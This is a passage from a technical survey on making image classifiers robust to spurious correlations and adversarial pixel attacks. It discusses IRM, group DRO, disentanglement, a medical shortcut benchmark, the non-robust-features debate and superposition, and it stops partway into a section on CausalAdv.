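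If $\Phi$ keeps only the colour, the best classifier gives a red digit an 80% chance of belonging to class 1 in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shape, the best classifier gives the class indicated by the shape a 75% chance in both environments, so the constraint holds.

This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking each constraint means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1. They first replace the constraints with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is a suitable measure, because it is zero when $w$ is optimal and varies more smoothly than the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. When $\Phi$ shrinks the colour feature almost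 to nothing, the best classifier gives that feature an enormous weight, so a penalty based on distance jumps at the point where colour disappears.

A learner could still cheat by shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ to match, which leaves every prediction the same while the penalty falls towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$. They prove that for linear predictors the single number 1.0 is enough, so $\Phi$ becomes the whole predictor and the objective is

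$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big\|^2 .$$

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any environment. The setting $\lambda$ balances invariance against accuracy.

The penalty's effect can be calculated in a simplified version where the label, colour and digit class are each coded as $\pm 1$ and the loss is squared error. The average product of colour and label is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, while the average product of digit class and label is 0.5 in both. Predicting 0.7 times the colour gives a total error of 1.02 over the two environments, but the gradients are $+0.14$ and $-0.14$, so the penalty is about 0.039. Predicting 0.5 times the digit class gives a total error of 1.5 and no penalty. The digit predictor therefore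 has the lower penalised error only if $\lambda$ is above about 12. The only other linear combination of the two features with no penalty is the constant prediction 0, which is worse because its total error is 2.

IRM has an inner and an outer optimisation, as minimax training does, but both lower the loss, so it is not a game between opponents. The inner one is used only to check whether some other classifier would do better in one of the environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this a "bi-leveled" problem. Although IRM never computes a worst case, they hope the result will have a low worst-case error across unseen environments.

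### When IRM fails

Coloured MNIST has two environments and one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that the relative size of these two numbers matters. In their model, the label shifts the average of some invariant features by the same amount in every environment, and the average of $d_e$ spurious features by an amount that varies with the environment. A function $f$ then mixes all the features into the observed data. If $f$ is linear, the best invariant predictor is the optimum of the IRM objective only when there are more than $d_e$ environments.

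With too few environments, several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grass and fences both indicate cows. In one country, the label shifts the grass measurement by 0.8 and the fence measurement by 0.4; in another, the shifts are 0.4 and 0.8. Their sum shifts by 1.2 in both countries, so with equal noise its relation to the label is the same in both. The sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and IRM selects a predictor that uses it alongside the cow's shape, because that predictor has a lower error than one that uses shape alone. In a third country, the sum may be unrelated to the label or related to it in the opposite direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the spurious features are predictive enough, a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy the IRM constraint and outperform the best invariant predictor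 in training. Photographs probably contain far more spurious features than any dataset has labelled environments.

For a nonlinear $f$, they construct a predictor that passes the test in training but fails outside the training environments. They place a ball around the average spurious features of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's images. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls and all features everywhere else, as ordinary training would. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so it scores almost the same on the objective as a truly invariant predictor. But nearly all images from a sufficiently different environment fall outside the balls, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough there, the predictor misclassifies almost all of them.

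This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it, and IRM's result on Coloured MNIST, which also used a nonlinear network, shows that training can find something better. That result is fragile, though. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) varies the Coloured MNIST set-up, and IRMv1 fails most visibly in the versions where colour is the invariant feature and the digit is not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tests coloured digits with two colours per label and reports that IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the images into environments, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. One possible reason is that if each colour occurs with only one label, colour predicts the label perfectly in every training environment, so IRM would not rule it out.

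### Two methods with a real opponent

Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group of training images, needs more information than IRM because its groups have to separate the images where colour and label agree from those where they disagree. With those groups, a rule that follows colour scores 0% on its worst group, while a rule that follows the digit scores 75% on every group. Using the two Coloured MNIST environments as the groups would not help, because colour is the better clue in both. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses.

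In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on photographs. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land, so that most birds appeared on the matching background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. In a second dataset, CelebA, the task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

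| Training | Waterbirds: average / worst group (%) | CelebA: average / worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

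Without extra regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, for instance by memorising them. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise. A short training run, or a penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, prevents this perfect fit. Fitting one group better then means fitting another worse. Group DRO prioritises the group with the highest loss, whereas ordinary training under the same restrictions fits the rare groups poorly.

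The adversarial classifier is the second method that sets up a real game between two networks. As in domain-adversarial training, the encoder's opponent is a network that takes the representation as input. But here the opponent is trained to predict the spurious attribute, such as the digit's colour, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

Hiding an attribute that correlates with the label conflicts with keeping the causal feature, and hiding the domain can cause the same conflict. On the pooled training images of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit class matches the label 75% of the time, so the digit class matches the colour $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 67.5\%$ of the time. The encoder can therefore reduce the opponent's accuracy at predicting colour to 50% only by hiding the digit class as well.

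Training on interventional data can avoid this conflict. If someone has set the colour at random in some of the images, colour and digit are independent there, and the encoder can hide one without hiding the other. In Sreekumar and Boddeti's experiment with points in a plane, the representations of the two attributes remained dependent even on the points where $B$ was random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence was 0.786 after ordinary training and 0.537 when those points received more weight, and the loss of accuracy also fell. Their algorithm, RepLIn, penalises this dependence on the interventional examples, where the causal graph implies there should be none. For linear models, they prove that such a penalty reduces the error under intervention if a large enough share of the training data is interventional. They also report that RepLIn outperformed ordinary training on images of faces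 and on text.

### Why images alone are not enough

Besides the images and their labels, each of these methods uses the source, group or colour of each image, or a record of interventions. Unsupervised disentanglement, an older approach, is meant to split images into their underlying factors, such as shape, colour and position, using only the images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

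The argument is easiest to see with two factors. Let stroke width $z_1$ and colour shade $z_2$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

These are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and they too determine the image completely, but each mixes width with shade. The distribution of images is exactly the same whether the true factors are $z_1$ and $z_2$ or $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, so no method can identify the true pair from images alone, however many are available. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist.

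*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real images may have structure that favours the right answer. Locatello and colleagues looked for such structure by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

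Pairs of images supply some of the missing information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies networks trained on two versions of each picture, such as the original and a cropped or recoloured copy. It models the original as $x = f(c, s)$ and the copy as $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, where $f$ is smooth and invertible. The content $c$ is what the alteration leaves unchanged, and the style $s$ is what it may change. Content may influence style, so the two can be correlated.

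Contrastive learning, one method that the theory covers, gives the two versions of a picture similar representations while keeping those of different pictures apart. A representation that matches across both versions cannot contain anything that the alteration changed. Keeping different pictures apart prevents the network from also discarding the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the learned representation contains all of the content and none of the style. The method recovers the content only as a block, up to an invertible transformation, so it may not separate individual content variables, but a classifier does not need them separated.

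In the proof, whoever chooses the alterations determines what counts as content. If the altered copies of a coloured digit always keep its colour, then colour is content by definition and the network will keep it. Recolouring each copy at random turns colour into style, but only someone who already suspects colour would do so. IRM has weaknesses, but it can be used without suspecting colour in advance.

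### A benchmark on medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tests separation on three tasks, each with one known confounder. The first is telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where stroke thickness correlates with the class. The second is detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where the fluid correlates with the patient's sex. The third is detecting drusen (deposits under the retina), where the drusen correlate with an artificial filter. The confounder matches the label in 95% of the training images and contradicts it in 95% of the images in the "inverted" test set.

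Most of their networks split the representation into one part for the task and one for the confounder, and penalise statistical dependence between the two. They compare three measures of dependence: distance correlation, mutual information estimated by a second network (MINE), and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The benchmark also includes the adversarial classifier and simple rebalancing, which repeats images with rare combinations until the correlation weakens. It does not include IRM or group DRO.

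The table gives results for digits, lungs and retina, in that order. The first column of numbers is the AUROC on the inverted test set, which is the percentage chance that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The second is how accurately a simple classifier can predict the confounder from the task part of the representation, or from the whole representation in the case of the adversarial classifier. An accuracy of 50% means the confounder is gone.

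| Method | AUROC, inverted test | Confounder still readable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 / 46 / 74 | 80 / 85 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 / 90 | 84 / 67 / 80 |
| Adversarial classifier | 96 / 64 / 93 | 59 / 69 / 76 |
| Adversarial classifier + rebalancing | 96 / 72 / 92 | 55 / 61 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 49 / 88 | 64 / 76 / 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 / 85 / 98 | 52 / 54 / 55 |
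| MINE | 98 / 85 / 97 | 48 / 52 / 53 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 / 84 / 97 | 52 / 50 / 54 |
| MMD | 91 / 49 / 82 | 72 / 82 / 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 / 77 / 93 | 98 / 60 / 96 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works best. Their results support this more clearly for the representation than for the predictions. On digits and lungs, rebalancing alone comes within a point of the best method, and the standard deviations on the lungs are 4 to 5 points. The gap is large only on the retina scans, where rebalancing scored 90 and the best method 98, but the result for rebalancing varied by 9 points between repetitions. Rebalancing left the confounder easy to read from the representation, so a network can evidently encode a spurious feature without relying on it much.

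On the lung data, distance correlation reached an AUROC of only 49 on its own, but 85 with rebalancing. The conflict described for the adversarial classifier would explain this, since features that predict the label well also reveal the confounder when the two agree in 95% of cases. MINE, by contrast, did well without rebalancing, but took 501 minutes to converge on the digits, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. Müller and Berens suspect that MMD gave poor separation because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula does not measure independence. It compares the distribution of one part with that of the other, so it is zero even when the two parts are identical copies.

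The benefit also depends on how strong the correlation is. On the digits, no method did much better than ordinary training until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of the training images of one class. Each test also involves a single known confounder, and Müller and Berens warn that a network can switch to another shortcut once it can no longer use the first.

### Coloured digits and pixel attacks

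Neither Arjovsky and colleagues nor Müller and Berens test their networks on adversarially perturbed images, so their accuracies measure robustness only to changes in colour, thickness or patient group. The theory does not establish robustness to attack either. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, every picture comes from a combination of content and style, and such pictures form a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. An attacker's perturbation will usually move a picture off that surface, and the theorem does not constrain the representation there. The IRM penalty likewise depends only on training images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction shows how differently a network can behave away from them.

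Coloured MNIST even gives a reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to diverge. A perturbation of 8/255 is too small to reverse a signal as strong as the red of a bright stroke or the green of a large meadow. A network that classifies digits by colour could therefore withstand this attack better than one that classifies them by shape, although it would misclassify 90% of the recoloured test images.

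## The mislabelled-image experiment: do attacks exploit spurious correlations?

A causal defence against pixel attacks assumes that small perturbations succeed because the network has learned spurious correlations. In an experiment that bears on this assumption, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to any person, and the networks still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

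### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 and perturbed each training image until the network assigned it to a chosen target class. They limited each perturbation so that the square root of the summed squared changes was at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. They then labelled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

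The researchers made two versions of the dataset, one with random target classes and one in which the target was always the next class in the list, so that all the cats were labelled "deer" and all the deer were labelled "dogs". They repeated the experiment on a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on clean ImageNet selection (%) |
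|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-rule result is more surprising. In that training set, every animal that looked like a deer was labelled "dog", so a network that learned visible shapes would call a clean deer a dog. The network could learn to call it a deer only from the faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of cats. It classified 43.7% of the clean images correctly, while guessing would give 10%, so those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class.

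The random version gives higher accuracy but weaker evidence. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. The feature is robust because the shift never changes its sign. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack then raises the feature slightly in images labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in images labelled "dog". This creates a faint correlation that a new network can learn from without using any non-robust feature.

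Goh (2019) measured the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model restricted to these features classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on the random version. After training on the fixed-rule version, its accuracy was only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features in that version point to the wrong class. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result in the table. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak may matter more than the comparison suggests.

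*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another comment on the experiment, suggests that the new network may merely be learning to imitate the old one, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the result holds when the two networks have different architectures. They add that if it is copying features, this is what they claimed.

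Others have reproduced the result, though its strength varies. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-rule version, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. His network predicted the true class for 23.7% of clean images and the class suggested by the misleading visible shapes for 40.4%.

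### From "predictive" to "spurious"

A causal reading of the experiment needs three premises: the patterns that attacks alter predict the label, these patterns do not help determine it, and a network that ignored them would resist attack. Defences such as CausalAdv, which aligns a network's behaviour on natural and attacked images, start from this kind of reading. The fixed-rule result supports the first premise for ordinary PGD attacks on networks trained with labels, but does not establish the other two.

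The second premise is a claim about the causal graph, and the experiment does not vary anything in that graph. The clean test images come from the same source as the training images, so a spurious correlation in one set also holds in the other. Nakkiran mentions aeroplanes, which usually appear against a blue background. An attack that makes a network classify a dog as an aeroplane may well make the picture slightly bluer, and a new network could learn to associate that tint with aeroplanes. It could equally learn something about the aeroplane's own surface. Either pattern would raise accuracy on clean images.

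Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model contains non-robust features but no spurious ones. They draw the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and then draw the image from a normal distribution centred on $y\mu$. Every feature that predicts the label is therefore an effect of the class.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a feature becomes a weakness. Suppose feature $A$ averages 1 for cows and $-1$ for camels, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature $B$ averages 0.1 for cows and $-0.1$ for camels, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its noise is independent of the noise in $A$. $B$ is faint but reliable. Its sign alone identifies the animal 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for $A$. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of $A + 40B$ and is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2, the average of $A + 40B$ for a cow falls from 5 to $-3.2$,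 and accuracy drops to about 8%. A classifier that uses only $A$ drops from 84.1% to 78.8%. Robustness here requires giving up $B$, but a causal defence that removes only spurious features would keep it, because $B$ is as much an effect of the class as $A$ is.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, offer evidence that might seem to support the second premise after all. They built one set of images meant to contain only non-robust features and another meant to contain only robust ones. They trained networks on each set by several methods, most of which learn without labels. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier using each network's representation, as a fraction of the accuracy reached with the original images. The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, were as follows.

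| Training method | Images with robust features | Images with non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning than real properties of the images. But their results show only that these features are hard to learn without labels, not that they are spurious. A contrastive or diffusion model has no labels to indicate which faint patterns matter, so it might ignore the faint texture of a cow's coat even though the texture belongs to the cow.

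Ilyas and colleagues also tested something close to the third premise. They altered a random starting image until an adversarially trained network represented it much like a chosen training image. The result should contain only the features of the training image that the adversarially trained network uses. They built a whole training set this way and trained a new network on it without any attacks. Under attacks with a budget of 0.5, the new network was 21.9% accurate, compared with 0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% after adversarial training.

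Removing non-robust features from the data gives some protection, but much less than adversarial training does. The protection nearly vanishes under the more common per-pixel budget of 8/255, where Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Li and colleagues also found little robustness under AutoAttack, and argue that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

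### Attacks that use no predictive feature

Nakkiran showed that an attack can succeed without the patterns that made the mislabelled images informative. His method attacks a network $f$ while consulting ten other networks $f_i$ with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. It looks for a perturbed image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

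where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The first term is small when $f$ chooses the target class, and the second is small when the other networks still recognise the true class. A pattern that all the networks associate with the target class would increase the second term, so the method tends to avoid such patterns.

With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these attacks fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network on only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 99.6% and transferred on 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new attacks. The resulting network gave the true class for only 2.5% of clean images, and gave the class that the rule assigned to the visible shapes for 75.9%. He calls these adversarial examples "bugs" because they exploit quirks of one trained network rather than general features of the photographs.

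Nakkiran also describes a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from $-1$ to $1$, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

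This example is a problem for the third premise, because the images contain no background, style or other spurious feature for a causal defence to remove. The model is vulnerable because it memorises wrong labels, and stopping training earlier prevents this.

Ilyas and colleagues accept these results but point out that fixing bugs would still leave attacks that exploit non-robust features. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how common each kind of attack is.

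Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. For each successful attack on a network, they gave the original and perturbed images to an ensemble of four networks with the same architecture but different random starts. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the ensemble's class probabilities for the two images, then divided it by the average distance for pairs of clean images from the two classes. The score is 0 if the ensemble's prediction did not change, which suggests a bug, and 1 if it changed as much as it does on average between clean images of the two classes.

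The table shows the percentage of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. One of the three networks was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a form of minimax training in which the opponent perturbs the network's weights rather than the images. A dash means that Crawford and colleagues give no figure for that budget.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
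|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

Bugs account for most successful attacks on the ordinary network at the smallest budget and for almost none at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues suggest that bugs often need smaller perturbations, but that gradient-based attacks tend to change predictive features when the budget is large enough. SAM reduced the share of bugs without making the predictive features harder to manipulate. Changing those features took an average budget of 0.013, or about 3/255, with or without SAM, but about 13/255 after adversarial training.

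Bugs can still matter at 8/255. The table records only what PGD happened to find, and Nakkiran's attacks succeeded almost every time at that budget while avoiding shared features. If a defence removed the shared features, an attacker could look for bugs instead. The figures don't show how many bugs a network defended this way would have, because Nakkiran attacked an ordinary network.

The score also treats a shared weakness as a sign of a predictive feature, although four networks with the same architecture and training procedure might share a weakness for other reasons. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum, and that the method may fail where training runs produce very different networks. Even a perfect version of the score would not test the second premise, because networks can share a reliance on grass as easily as on coat texture.

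The score does help explain why filtered training images give only weak protection. If bugs were responsible, most attacks on a network trained on those images should score low, but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to lack them. A causal defence that filters its training data could have the same problem.

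### Interference between stored features

A third account places the weakness in how a network stores its features. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, which forces some features to share directions. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction of length 1, a later layer that reads feature $j$ along its own direction obtains

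$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "cow" direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the "cow" reading, even though nothing cow-like has appeared in the image.

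Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in a task where they controlled every feature. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. Under a limit on overall size, the perturbation that most raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ is

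$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Because the directions overlap, this attack changes the evidence for unrelated classes as well as for classes $j$ and $k$. The network can then give the wrong answer even though the class with the largest total, and therefore the true label, is the same as before.

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This agreement is unsurprising, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The transfer result is more informative. Attacks on one network fooled another 5% of the time when the two arranged their features differently, and up to 98% when the arrangements were similar. So an attack that transfers between networks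 need not exploit a non-robust pattern in the data, although Ilyas and colleagues proposed that it does, and Crawford and colleagues' score relies on that assumption.

Every input in this task is real evidence for its class, which is the important point for the causal reading. The network is vulnerable because it lacks room to store the evidence separately. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers trained on four photograph datasets, mostly after inserting a narrow layer that forces features to overlap.

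*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. A network stores more features when each is rarely active, so they could control superposition by changing how often features were active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored pairs of features in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

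Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they compared versions trained against attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder, which tries to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, had a lower error on the more robust versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect and does not show that reducing superposition would make a real classifier robust. They also suggest that the mislabelled images were informative because attacks activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. That could reconcile their account with Ilyas and colleagues' result, but they did not test this explanation.

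Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links the two accounts by asking which features adversarial training removes. He used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features whose values went up to 6 and 70 weak ones whose values went up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

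The exact match depends heavily on the experiment's design. Elimadi set the attack budget at 10% of the average size of the input, which for these data is more than four times the largest value of a weak feature, so an attacker could create or erase weak features. The networks also reconstruct their inputs and do not predict classes, so none of the features is spurious in the causal sense. Adversarial training removed the weak features because they were weak, and the network lost real information about its input.

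### What each account predicts for a causal defence

If attacks mainly exploit spurious features, a network that learns to ignore backgrounds and styles should also resist pixel attacks, even without training on perturbed images. Both kinds of robustness should increase as the network relies less on spurious features.

If attacks mainly exploit faint effects of the class, a defence that preserves all the causal features will leave the model vulnerable. To resist these attacks, the model would have to give up some of those features, which would probably lower its accuracy on clean images. A causal defence could still improve robustness if it discarded faint features along with spurious ones, but the improvement would not be due to the causal graph.

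If the bugs account is right, removing spurious features should help little. Measures that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, such as early stopping or SAM, should help more. An attack designed for the particular defended network should also expose weaknesses that transferred attacks miss.

Under superposition, dropping spurious features could help indirectly, because the network has fewer features to store and they may interfere less with each other. This benefit could disappear if the network fills the freed space with other features, or if the defence stores style alongside content in the same number of dimensions.

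Many causal defences also train on perturbed images, which could help under any of the four accounts. A fair test therefore has to compare each of these defences with the same adversarial training without the causal component.

A variant of the mislabelled-image experiment could test the second premise directly. Researchers could perturb pictures of camels until a network trained on cows in pastures classifies them as cows, then label these pictures "cow" and train a new network on them. If the new network recognised cows in clean pictures equally well on beaches and pastures, the perturbations must have contained patterns that belong to the animal. If it recognised cows only on pastures, the patterns probably came from the grass.

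## CausalAdv: aligning natural and attacked images

CausalAdv adds a causal component to adversarial training. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely too heavily on spurious correlations between an image's label and its style. The paper, first titled *CausalAdv*, appeared at a conference in 2022 as *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*.

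CausalAdv assumes that a perturbation too small for people to notice leaves everything relevant to the task unchanged, and so must act through nuisance factors. This overlooks faint features of the object itself, such as the texture of a cow's coat.

### Content, style and a common effect

Learning a causal graph from pixels is hard, so Zhang and colleagues draw theirs from background knowledge. Content $C$ and style $S$ cause the natural image $X$, and content also causes the label $Y$:

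$$S \to X \leftarrow C \to Y, \qquad (X, Y, \theta) \to E, \qquad (X, E) \to \tilde X.$$

Here $E$ is the perturbation and $\tilde X$ is the image the network receives. The perturbation depends on the image, its label and the parameters $\theta$ of the attacked network. Without the arrow from $\theta$, the graph describes a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the network. Without the arrow from $X$, it describes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images.

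Content and style have no common cause in this graph, so they are independent. The graph therefore leaves out the confounder that links cows to grass. Style becomes informative about the label only once the image is known, because content and style both cause the image, and learning the value of a common effect usually makes its causes dependent.

Suppose a pixel's brightness is the sum of two parts. The animal contributes 0 if it is a dark cow and 1 if it is a pale camel, and the light contributes 0 in shade and 1 in sun. All four combinations are equally common, so knowing the light alone doesn't help identify the animal. But a brightness of 1 means either a cow in the sun or a camel in the shade, so if we also know that the sun was shining, the animal must be a cow.

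Zhang and colleagues call this dependence between $S$ and $Y$, given $X$, a spurious correlation. The name seems misleading, because allowing for the light is the correct way to judge the animal's colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume in their theorem on data augmentation that the image fully determines both content and style. Under that assumption the dependence disappears, because knowing the style adds no information about $Y$ beyond what the image already provides.

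The CausalAdv paper also claims that a network can do well on ordinary data by fitting the link between style and label while dropping the content, and cites Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled-image experiment as consistent with this. But the paper's own graph appears to rule this out, because it connects the label $Y$ to the natural image only through the content $C$. An image feature that carries no information about $C$ therefore carries none about $Y$. If the graph is right, the patterns that made the mislabelled images informative must reflect content.

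### An attack as a soft intervention

Zhang and colleagues write the perturbation as the output of a mechanism,

$$E := \mathcal{M}(X, Y, \theta, U_E),$$

where $U_E$ covers any remaining randomness, such as the random starting point of PGD. The hard intervention $do(E = 0)$ fixes the perturbation at zero, so the network receives natural images. An attack is a soft intervention. It keeps $E$ dependent on the same causes but replaces the mechanism with one that looks for the most damaging perturbation:

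$$E_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|E'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(h(X + E'; \theta), Y\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ its loss. The resulting distribution of perturbed images and labels, $P_\theta(\tilde X, Y)$, is the adversarial distribution. It carries the subscript $\theta$ because it changes whenever training changes the network. Neither intervention acts on $C$ or $S$. CausalAdv's opponent therefore controls only the pixels, as in adversarial training.

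To explain why attacks work, Zhang and colleagues expand the label probabilities over the possible styles $s$:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s), \qquad P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X) = \sum_s P_\theta(s \mid \tilde X)\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X, s).$$

The CausalAdv paper argues that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so the damage must come from the change in $P(Y \mid X, s)$, the link between style and label. But the expansion is an identity that holds for any variable, including content, so it does not show that attacks exploit style.

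### From two alignments to four losses

If the trouble is a difference between two distributions, a natural remedy is to make them alike. CausalAdv starts from the objective

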